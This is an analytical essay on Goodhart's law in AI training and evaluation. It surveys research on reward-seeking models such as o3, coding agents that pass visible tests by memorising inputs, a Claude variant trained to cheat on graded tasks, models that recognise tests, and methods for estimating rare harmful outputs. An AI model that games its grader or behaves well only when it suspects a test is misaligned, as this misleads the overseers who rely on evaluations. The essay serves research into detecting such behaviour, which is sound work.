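The effect may not appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the measurements on o3, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on how a developer trains.

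### Why training might spread reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training even if the reward ignores it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In the simplest case, each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, and

change in the trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

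where the trait is 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. Suppose that 20% of answers involve reasoning about the grader, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The covariance is 0.032 and the average reward is 0.44, so one round of training raises the share from 20% to 27%. After ten such rounds it is 94%.

The paper begins with a small artificial model rewarded only for the quality of its actions. The experimenters made a second trait correlate with quality. That trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, but it couldn't change if no available action displayed it.

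Skeptics say that reward strengthens the habits that led to it, as the equation describes. But thinking about the grader can be one of those habits. Whether it becomes more common depends on how often it occurs at the start of training and how much it helps earn reward.

Diverse training may help reward-seeking spread. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking, which involves reasoning about reward, with habits that earn high reward without that reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough.

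A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that on each kind of task, a model uses a habit specific to that kind 10% of the time and reasons about the grader 0.01% of the time. Suppose also that both always succeed, and that each round of training doubles the weight of whatever succeeded. After twenty rounds on one kind of task, both weights have doubled twenty times, so the specific habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the model instead trains for one round on each of twenty kinds of task, each specific habit doubles once, but reasoning about the grader doubles twenty times because it works on all of them, and it ends up about 500 times as common as any specific habit. Real models would probably carry less over from one task to the next, which would weaken the effect.

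If this is right, a common remedy for a bad proxy could make matters worse. Developers often add training tasks that a model can't succeed at by following the proxy instead of the goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will do well on the new tasks too.

Most of the evidence for this account still comes from simplified models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several ways of training language models. Researchers could eventually use such measurements to answer Shlegeris's question about frequency. The measurements also show that developers partly control that frequency, since they choose the tasks and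 rewards.

### Tests that a model recognizes

The guarantee of c/q depends on how often a model mistakes a test for real use, which developers can measure only indirectly. One way is to read the reasoning that some models write out before they act. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two snapshots of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite a study of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of a sample of training episodes, a monitor reading the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Counting written remarks about tests can therefore underestimate awareness.

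Even when a model openly discusses whether it is being tested, it can be hard to tell what it believes. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities training, models' reasoning about their situation was sometimes too elaborate for researchers to tell. A model may also recognize a safety test but misjudge what it rewards, concluding, for example, that it should follow every instruction when the test rewards refusing dangerous ones.

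Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about how someone might be evaluating them, yet respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A strategic model would do the reverse. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

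An experiment at Anthropic also found worse behavior under grading. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat on many kinds of graded tasks. In situations that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to help with such things by presenting them as graded tasks.

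An average over all situations would describe this model badly. A developer would do better to measure its error separately when a grader seems to be present and when none does, then weight the two errors by how often each situation occurs in real use. This works as long as the developer can create both situations convincingly.

Recent models cheat less in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while several other developers' models had rates above 10%. If these rates hold in real use and each chance to cheat is independent, an agent with 100 chances has a 55% probability of cheating at least once at the 0.8% rate and a 98% probability at the 4.1% rate. Gray Swan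 therefore recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero.

A low rate of misbehavior in testing is good evidence about small, frequent harms, which users can also notice and report. It is much weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, especially if the model can distinguish them from tests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehavior of current AIs as still somewhat incoherent, though increasingly like that of systems that aim to do well in training and evaluation. An incoherent system is less able to act strategically, so its test averages are more likely to hold in deployment.

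How far to trust tests of a more coherent system depends on why the system seeks the grader's approval. If approval is its only goal, a tester can expose the problem by rewarding something the developer plainly doesn't want and checking whether the system does it. If it seeks approval only to protect some other goal, it may recognize such a test and behave well. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both motives, so their measurements don't distinguish between them. A developer who can't rule out the second motive needs limits on what the system is able to do, and those limits have to hold even if the system faked good behavior in every test.

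## Telling the four failures apart in a real case

Few disappointing results come from a system gaming its grader. Noise, values outside the tested range, or the developer's own intervention on the measure can do similar damage, and each calls for a different guarantee. Four checks help to separate these causes, and the later checks matter only if the earlier ones leave part of the result unexplained.

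### Four checks, in order

The first step is to score a sample of the chosen options again with a second measure whose errors are independent of the proxy's. If the options do as well on it as on the proxy, nothing has gone wrong yet. If they fall short by the amount shrinkage predicts, the error behaves like noise. A larger shortfall means some other failure is present, but doesn't show which one.

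For code, the second measure can be another set of tests. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 50 of 229 patches that passed automatically generated tests failed the reference tests or the project's existing ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 points lower. The paper calls this gap reward hacking, and some of it plainly was, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But an honest programmer who built every feature and failed to connect them would show the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill explains part of them.

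The sample also has to be large enough to rule out noise. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that accepts changes to itself only if they pass a validation test. Accepted changes raised the validation score by 0.006 on average, while performance on fresh tasks fell by 0.049. Noise can produce opposite signs at these sizes, although the paper argues that it can't. Even with 60 fresh tasks in each of the six runs and a success rate of about 25%, the standard error of the change would be about 0.03.

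Second, raise the optimization pressure in stages and plot the second measure against the proxy score. A straight rising line fits noise. A line that levels off fits a checker with constant error rates, as Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows for a model that draws n answers and submits a random one of those the checker accepts:

chance of success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Suppose a developer draws several answers from a model and submits the first one a checker accepts. If the model is right 30% of the time and the checker misjudges a tenth of right answers and a tenth of wrong ones, the chance of submitting a correct answer rises from 27% with one draw to 78% with ten. More draws never lower it, and it levels off at about 79%. If the developer submits the top-scoring answer instead, the success rate approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are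 correct. If success falls as the number of draws grows, then some higher scores are less trustworthy than lower ones.

The tasks should be the same at every stage. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry programming problems until their code passed the unit tests. Problems that took more tries tended to be harder, and more of their passing solutions were wrong. Allowing more tries can therefore lower the average quality of passing solutions even if quality doesn't fall on any single problem. When wrong solutions carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten.

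Maier and colleagues point out that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Staged tests find it only after optimization has gone past it, and the curve gives no assurance about what happens beyond its last reviewed point.

The third check compares options that scored well unaided with options that someone pushed up to the same score. If the pushed ones are worse, the failure is causal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) observes that tests are a symptom of good code and don't cause it, so an agent told to add unit tests can write ones that pass without the effort that normally goes with them.

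The fourth test is to vary what the optimized party believes about the measure while holding everything else fixed. If its behavior changes with the belief, it is responding to the measure. A school can tell two groups of students different things, but a language model may not believe what it is told. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model concluded that a stated grader preference was a trap and did the opposite, which is one reason they instilled beliefs by training on documents. It also helps to keep an unaltered copy of the model for comparison. In their early snapshot of o3, both sets of documents made broken promises rarer than they were before training, probably because both mentioned honesty repeatedly.

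### An invented case: patches chosen by a test suite

Suppose a model writes n patches for each of 100 bugs, and for each bug the developer keeps the patch that passes the largest share of a test suite. Engineers then rate the chosen patches from 0 to 1 without seeing their test scores. All figures here are invented.

| Patches drawn (n) | Test score (M) | Reviewed quality (G) | M − G | Quality predicted from noise alone |
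| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The last column uses a shrinkage factor of 0.8, which the developer estimated from ordinary patches. Up to n = 10, noise explains the whole gap between score and quality. At n = 100, quality is 0.05 below the prediction, which could be chance, because if quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 patches has a standard error of 0.03. At n = 1,000, the shortfall is 0.27. Noise accounts for only about 0.10 of the final gap, and normally distributed noise can't make quality fall while the score rises.

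A rarer kind of random error could make quality drop. Suppose a fault in the test machinery gave one patch in 450 a score of 0.98 regardless of its quality. Best-of-1,000 would have an 89% chance of drawing such a patch, and quality would drop back to about 0.61, close to that of an ordinary patch. The developer can check for this by running the suite again, because a random fault would rarely hit the same patch twice. We'll assume the second run gives similar scores.

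Drawing more patches from the same model doesn't change how good any of them is. Patches that score 0.98 are therefore poor on average however many are drawn, and best-of-1,000 only finds them more often. Poor patches may score this well because the tests overlook something important, which would make the failure extremal. They may also score well because the developer told the model to raise the score, or because the model exploits the tests for reasons of its own.

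To find out, the developer can generate patches under three conditions and review those that score 0.98. Each explanation, on its own, predicts a different pattern of average quality.

| Explanation | Tests hidden | Tests visible, model told to fix the bug | Tests visible, model told to raise the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremal | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Causal | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

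The comparison has to be between patches with equal scores, because a model that can't see the tests will reach 0.98 less often. The developer should also score every patch on a clean copy of the suite, in case a patch has altered the tests.

If the pattern is extremal, he can keep an average-case guarantee by stopping at n = 100, or he can write tests for whatever the bad patches have in common. If it is causal, he can drop the instruction and measure the average again. If it is adversarial, limiting n does little, because the model may write more bad patches as it gets better at spotting weak tests. He needs a guarantee that covers any patch the model could write. Tests that the model can't see or guess would make that guarantee easier to get.

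### A legal model trained on surface features

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. They prompted the model to finish with its answer and limited each response to 256 tokens. They then used 320 new questions to compare the model before and after training.

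| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

During training the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The collapse doesn't show in the true reward because a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, so a model that stops answering scores about the same as one that guesses. The percentages in the table imply an average true reward of 0.10 before training and 0.035 after. If a missing answer had counted as wrong, the average would have gone from 0 to −0.86.

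Independent noise can't explain a fall this far below the starting point. Nothing suggests an adversary either, though nobody varied the model's information about its reward. The model learned to produce exactly what was rewarded, which explains the result without any hidden aim.

The data best fit a causal failure that became much worse when responses reached a hard length limit. Training directly increased citations, jargon and length, none of which makes an answer right. That alone might have left accuracy near 50%. But responses grew from an average of 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, and the answer came last, so the extra text seems to have pushed it past the limit. This second failure is extremal, because added length did little harm until responses reached the limit.

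Sahoo and Shenk can't rule out that the model learned to avoid committing to an answer. They prove that never answering is optimal under their reward, but the proof shows an advantage only over short answers. A long response with room to spare would lose nothing by adding an answer, so crowding out seems more likely. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right. They could also run the third check at that limit by drawing many responses from the untrained model and picking those with the highest proxy scores. If these were more accurate than the trained model's responses at the same scores, that would confirm the causal part.

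Their experience also shows how a second measure can fail. They designed a score to detect responses that look lawyerly without being right, but built it from the same three features as the reward. The score depended almost entirely on length, and after training it was close to its maximum for nearly every response, right or wrong.

An average-case guarantee would have been enough here, as long as someone measured the average on the trained model. Accuracy on an 84-question test fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, so the failure was common enough to find without a worst-case search. The study covers a single run with a reward designed to ignore correctness, so it illustrates what such a failure looks like but not how often real rewards cause one.

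### What the checks can miss

Real results will seldom match one row of the invented table because, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, the failures often occur together. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes how an agent rewarded by the measure may create extremal failures or make regressional ones worse. For instance, the coding model might look for behavior the tests don't cover. The gap in the tests is then extremal, and the model's use of it is adversarial. Hiding the tests might raise quality from 0.61 to only 0.72, instead of 0.88, because some patches would still fall into the gap by accident. Closing the gap helps against both accidental and adversarial failures, but a limit on n is reliable only against the accidental ones.

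*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) calls it an open question whether anyone can clearly distinguish honest optimization of a flawed proxy from deliberate exploitation. The fourth check tests only whether behavior depends on beliefs about the measure, which is usually enough to choose a guarantee.

Passing the fourth check is weaker evidence than failing it. If there is a serious chance that the model is strategic, passing all four checks doesn't justify a weaker guarantee, because a strategic model may recognize the checks. Results from weak models don't help much either. Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that are capable of them.

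### Do the failures appear in order?

*Embedded Agency* roughly orders the failures by how much optimization they take to appear, from regressional through causal and extremal to adversarial. If that order were reliable, a developer who optimized only lightly could skip the checks for the later failures. Demski and Garrabrant put adversarial failure last for two reasons. Adversaries don't want to start manipulating until testing is over, and those that arise from the system's own optimization don't appear until it is powerful.

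The order holds for noise, which affects even the mildest selection, but it is less reliable for the other failures. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* gives the example of someone who moves a cup to catch more water and breaks it against a wall, a causal failure that takes very little optimization. In Gans's example of a model with three possible outputs, 19 draws were enough for an extremal failure to eliminate the gain.

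Outside adversaries fit the order worst because they respond to what they can gain, even when selection is mild. The school with a pass mark of 0.7 admitted about 40% of its applicants, and students still had good reason to game the test. The legal model's accuracy was already falling in the first tenth of its training.

Demski and Garrabrant use the order only to warn against stopping after the first failure is solved. That warning is sound, but we can't infer from the order that light pressure rules out causal or adversarial failure.

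### Would other categories change the guarantee?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme defines adversarial failure by the presence of an agent and the other failures by statistical patterns, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. The post's writer came to think this mixture was probably the best anyone can do, but still found "adversarial" too broad. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

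The four failures can overlap. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether an AI system that drugs people to change what they want is an extremal failure, a causal one or a fifth type. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* uses nearly the same behavior, writing tests that pass without checking much, to illustrate both extremal and causal failure. In such cases, a developer who chose a guarantee by the label could choose the wrong one. The label matters much less if the developer asks instead whether the system can find and exploit the gap between the proxy and the goal.

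*A Model of Goodhart's Law* removes the inconsistency by separating how a proxy fails from who causes the failure. It lists four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, tampering by the agent, and outside changes in the environment. Each can happen naively, through an honest attempt to raise the proxy, or adversarially. This makes it easier to choose a guarantee, because the mechanism shows where the errors are, and the split between naive and adversarial cases shows whether anyone is looking for them. But the paper defines an adversary too narrowly, as someone whose goal conflicts with the designer's. The sports agency that promoted high-commission players had a goal merely unrelated to the scout's, and the scout still needed protection from the agency.

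*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts failures by which part of the designer's causal model was wrong. This helps with repairing the model, but it treats adversarial failure as just another change in the world since the designer studied it. A designer could then respond to fraud as he would to a change in the weather. The post warns that precautions against random noise will probably fail against noise that someone has selected, so its users still have to separate adversarial changes from natural ones before they choose a guarantee.

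The category of outside changes covers a case that Garrabrant's four don't. Suppose an update to a software library introduces bugs that the developer's test suite doesn't cover. The proxy gets worse although nobody has optimized harder or tried to exploit it. The developer can detect this by reviewing patches at n = 1 again. If their quality has dropped too, he has to re-estimate the average error before using any bound that depends on it.

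## What worst-case treatment costs and when the stakes justify it

Diagnosing a failure shows which guarantee would cover it, but not whether the guarantee is worth its drawbacks. Suppose a town routes traffic with an AI system that can't determine whether residents care only about speed or also want quiet streets. Policy A sends cars through side streets, and policy B keeps them on main roads.

| Policy | Value if residents want speed | Value if they want quiet | Average, at 90% speed and 10% quiet | Worst case |
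| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3 |

Averaging over the two goals favors A, while judging each policy only by its worst result favors B. Choosing B over A lowers the town's result by 3.1 points on average. B does 6 points worse than A if residents want speed and 23 points better if they want quiet.

If quiet has probability w, A averages 10 − 30w and B averages 4 − w. Averaging therefore switches to B once w passes 6/29, or about 21%, while the worst-case rule picks B however unlikely quiet is. The threshold is A's possible gain over B divided by the sum of that gain and A's possible loss relative to B. If A were worth −200 to residents who want quiet, averaging would switch at about 3%, so it can be very cautious when it includes the true size of the loss.

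### Is an average over goals enough?

Stuart Armstrong has argued that a system can largely avoid Goodhart's law by maximizing an average over all the goals its designers might have. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski answers that an average of flawed proxies is also a flawed proxy. It may withstand more optimization than any one of them, but he sees no reason why it wouldn't eventually break down as badly.

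He also points out that averaging can sacrifice the true goal completely. If every candidate goal is scaled from 0 to 1 and the true one has probability w, an option worth 0 on the true goal and 1 on all the others averages 1 − w. An option worth 1 on the true goal and 0 on the others averages w, so averaging is guaranteed to protect the true goal only if w is above one half.

Armstrong replied that this holds only if the true goal's value is roughly linear in resources. If people lose a great deal of value when something essential disappears, the size of that loss can protect it even when the probability is small, as the loss of 200 did for quiet. Demski agreed that extra assumptions could help. He expects candidate goals to overlap because they fit the same evidence, but doubts they overlap enough.

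Uncertainty about the true goal gives no protection if it is symmetric around the proxy. *All I know is Goodhart*, a post by Armstrong, describes a factory whose owner wants nails but uses the number of straight metal pieces as a proxy. A system might assign equal probability to the owner's goal and its mirror image, which is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. The two goals average out to the number of metal pieces, so the system maximizes the proxy just as it would if the proxy were the true goal.

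The owner also expects that turning all available metal into straight pieces would leave him worse off than ordinary production, which rules out the mirror-image goal. If full optimization raises the proxy from 20 to 100, he must expect the proxy error to grow by more than 80. A reader objected that this expectation counts against only one policy, and that the system may find a very different one that scores 99 and fails in another way. The objection is right unless the system's beliefs connect the errors of different policies.

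Neither averaging nor the worst-case rule helps if the true goal is missing from the list. Suppose residents care most about the air at a school on the main road, so that A is worth 5 and B is worth −50. The worst-case rule still picks B. Armstrong accepts this limit in a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. If a system's target mentions only economic output and human survival, no way of combining them will make it take happiness into account.

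When the list is complete, that post favors averaging, because the minimum ignores the size of the trade-offs between goals. Under the minimum, a policy worth a million points for speed and 2.99 for quiet would rank below B, whose worst result is 3. Armstrong argues that anyone with a good reason to prefer the minimum can build that reason into the average, for instance by increasing the loss assigned to the outcome they fear.

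Average-case planning works if the planner can estimate the probabilities and losses, but sometimes he can't. Suppose an opponent can place one landmine on any of ten roads. A driver who always takes the same road will hit the mine every time once the opponent learns his habit, while a driver who picks a road at random will hit it one time in ten. The driver can't start from a fixed probability for each road, because the opponent's choice depends on his. Assuming the worst placement is then an accurate forecast of what the opponent will do.

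### Between the average and the minimum

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that a developer can use when they know the probabilities only roughly. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models* (2025) describes the rule as taking the worst expected value over a set of probability models. If the town believes that the probability of quiet is between 5% and 15%, A's worst expected value is 5.5 and B's is 3.85, so the rule picks A. If the range is 5% to 30%, A's worst expected value falls to 1 and B's to 3.7, so the rule picks B. A variant by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaces the fixed range with a KL penalty, so that probabilities far from the best guess count for less.

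The estimates themselves can also be treated cautiously. *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* recommends subtracting a multiple of each estimate's standard error before comparing options, with a larger multiple when there are more options. It suggests two standard errors for about 40 options and five for 200,000. Five is stricter than necessary, because with normal errors only one option in 3.5 million is overrated by that much, and about 4.4 would match 200,000. In the raffle with 100 widgets, the deduction is about 2.3 standard errors, which lowers a book's score from 10 to 7.7 and the best widget's from about 11 to 1.7. The deduction corrects the choice without a prior, but like any estimate of noise, it can fail if the errors have heavy tails.

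### What the main methods cover and what they give up

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* works out the best strategy for someone who knows only that the true goal is close to the proxy. That strategy depends on the measure of closeness. In the table, R is the largest density ratio and C is the average density ratio under π.

| What he knows about the error under μ | Guaranteed value of G | Best strategy |
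| --- | --- | --- |
| Its average size is at most c | E_π[M] − c · R | Pick at random from the top fraction (a quantilizer) |
| Its root-mean-square is at most c | E_π[M] − c · √C | Give each option above a cutoff a weight proportional to its lead over the cutoff |
| Its largest value is at most c | E_π[M] − c | Take the highest score among options that occur under μ |

The middle strategy has the same form as the inference-time pessimism of Huang and colleagues. With each row down the table, the designer knows more about the error and can optimize harder. All three guarantees still exclude options that never occur under μ.

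The post also answers an old objection to randomized strategies, that a capable agent would remove its own randomness. An agent with an ordinary goal would have reason to, because a mixture of policies is never better than the best policy in it. Under a worst-case rule, a mixture can be better. If one policy is worth 10 under one possible goal and 0 under another, and a second policy is worth the reverse, each has a worst case of 0. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an expected 5 under either goal, so the agent has no reason to remove the randomness. One drawback is that after each observation, the agent must consider how it would have acted in situations that didn't arise.

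Karwowski and colleagues train an agent for the least favorable goal within a given angle of the proxy. Their method rewards movement in the proxy's direction and subtracts a penalty for movement at right angles to it, multiplied by the tangent of the given angle. In the earlier example of an agent dividing its time between two activities, an angle of 37 degrees leads it to spend two thirds of its time on one and a third on the other, which is where early stopping would also halt it. This split is worth between 1.33 and 1.67, depending on which goal within that angle is the true one. Maximizing the proxy is worth between 1 and about 2.24, so the agent gives up the chance of getting about 2.24 to avoid the risk of getting only 1.

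In the experiments, this cautious early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the simulated world. The loss was smaller when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. Designers can therefore avoid much of the loss by measuring the proxy better before they choose how cautious to be, for example by having experts judge a sample of behavior.

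Adversarial training applies the worst-case idea to inputs. For each training picture, the developer searches for the small change that causes the largest error, then trains the classifier on the changed picture. The search covers only the kinds and sizes of change that the developer allowed, so it may not cover an attacker who rotates the picture instead. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, also cites evidence that protecting against one kind of change can weaken protection against another.

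### How much robustness developers have achieved

FAR.AI describes a "robustness tax", meaning that making a system more robust lowers its ordinary performance. In 2022, the leading image classification method with a mathematical guarantee classified 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 91% for the best ordinary classifier. Its guarantee held for 77.8% of pictures under extremely small changes, and for 54.6% when the changes were three times as large but still invisible to people. High average skill also didn't make KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, reliable in the worst case. An opponent trained specifically to beat it won 97% of their games, and training that opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

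Those results are old, but more recent language models show a similar gap between average and worst case. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. The researchers first took each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers to every request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
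| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of the harmful answers from Llama and Qwen were real, unless the AI model that judged the answers was much less accurate on those two models than on Olmo. Judging mistakes could explain much of the rise if they were frequent enough. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful one. But Olmo's result implies that the judge made such mistakes at most about twice in 100,000 answers to a typical request.

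Innocent rewording also raised the risk of a harmful answer. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk rose from about one in eight million to 28% when another model paraphrased the question. The models tested are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so these rates don't apply to those systems. But the experiment shows that a model can fail rarely on a fixed list of questions and often on other questions that mean the same thing.

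FAR.AI recommends building systems that tolerate failures in their parts, because making every part robust has proved so hard. One way is to reduce the pressure on a weak part. For example, training a model to imitate people gives it much less incentive to exploit a reward model's errors than training it to raise the reward model's score. FAR.AI's standard for success also allows some attacks to work, such as tricking an AI system into giving up 10% more in a trade or diverting most of its resources for a while, as long as nobody can use the system to cause a catastrophe.

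### When a failure is affordable

Whether to require a worst-case guarantee depends on how much harm a failure does and whether it can be undone, which are separate questions from what causes it. Spammers constantly try to get past spam filters, but a company can still judge its filter by average performance because a missed message does little harm. The error in an engineer's estimate of a bridge's strength may be purely random, but the bridge still needs a wide safety margin because a collapse can't be undone.

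Suppose a system makes ten million decisions and fails on one in a million, so we should expect ten failures. If each costs $1,000, the total is $10,000, or a tenth of a cent per decision, and few worst-case methods would be cheap enough to be worth using. If any one failure would be irreversible and disastrous, the same rate is intolerable, because the chance of at least one failure is 99.995%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in a billion.

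Most applications fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose a developer measures a failure rate of one in a million under μ, and the system makes ten million decisions. At that rate, he should expect about ten failures. If one failure in a hundred is irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible failure is about 10%. But the failure rate has to describe the decisions the system makes after optimization. If selection can make failures 100 times as common, he should plan for up to 1,000 failures.

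### Retraining when no single decision matters much

In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano gives conditions under which average performance is enough. He calls a setting low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much and developers care only about the system's average performance over a period far longer than they need to gather new data and retrain it. Developers then don't have to anticipate every unusual situation, because although the system may do badly for a time when situations change, retraining on the new decisions corrects it before the losses add up to much.

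To make this precise, he scores each decision by the expected result if the system makes it and then acts as an aligned system would from then on. The total loss compared with an aligned system is the sum of the losses from the individual decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Up to a constant factor, the aim is to keep the total loss below

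ρ · k · √T

With ρ at $1,000, k at 100 and T at ten million, the bound is about $316 million, leaving out the constant. That is only 3% of the $10 billion the system could lose by getting every decision as wrong as possible. After a billion decisions, the share falls to 0.3%. If retraining took 10,000 decisions to have an effect, the bound for ten million decisions would exceed the largest possible loss and be useless.

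The argument assumes that no single decision can cause a loss greater than ρ, so it fails if one decision can cause an irreversible disaster. It also assumes that the system cannot corrupt its own training or take control of resources faster than developers can retrain it. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, and Christiano relies on informal reasons to expect similar bounds for neural networks.

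Above all, the argument depends on a good measure of how well each decision turned out. Retraining on a flawed proxy doesn't correct the proxy. If the proxy makes every decision $1 worse, ten million decisions lose $10 million, no matter how much retraining follows. A developer relying on this argument therefore has to keep measuring G, or something close to it, on the new decisions. Christiano warns that even in a low-stakes world, things could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

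It seems premature to say, as a reader later did, that existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem. When Højmark and colleagues set o3's grader against its users, o3 increasingly followed the grader.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Developers can sometimes avoid full worst-case treatment by measuring how rare the failures are, but direct sampling measures rare failures poorly. If 2,000 trials show no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, which would mean 15,000 failures in ten million decisions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) makes the same point about OpenAI's report of a 0.0% rate for one kind of misbehavior in GPT-6 Astra: observing no failures does not establish the failure rate.

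Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the change. They weight each harmful answer by a density ratio, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, and 50 × 0.001/500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would produce no harmful ones 95% of the time. In their tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

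They also forecast the riskiest question a model will receive. If one question in a thousand has a failure chance above 10%, a thousand new questions will include at least one of them 63% of the time. These forecasts were accurate when the researchers split 7,725 reworded requests into one part for estimation and another for testing. The forecast holds only if real users ask questions similar to those used for estimation, and someone looking for the worst question would not.

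Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a failure survives safety training. In one example, they trained a model to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. They then shifted the model's word probabilities in the opposite direction to the training, past their values in the original model, until 124 of 1,024 answers contained the insecure comparison. They used those failures to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate was changing, and extended a straight line back to the trained model.

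Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method estimated rates of about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labeled answers, where direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands. But the line has to stay fairly straight over a long distance. In the password example, an error of 0.2 in its slope would change the estimate by a factor of three.

An error of that size is often acceptable. If the estimated rate is one in a million, ten million decisions will produce between 3 and 30 failures, and the developer can budget for either number at $1,000 each. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) argues that the choice of method should depend on whether overestimating or underestimating the risk would be worse. One method it tested tends to overestimate rare failures, which makes it worse when both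 mistakes matter equally but better when missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm.

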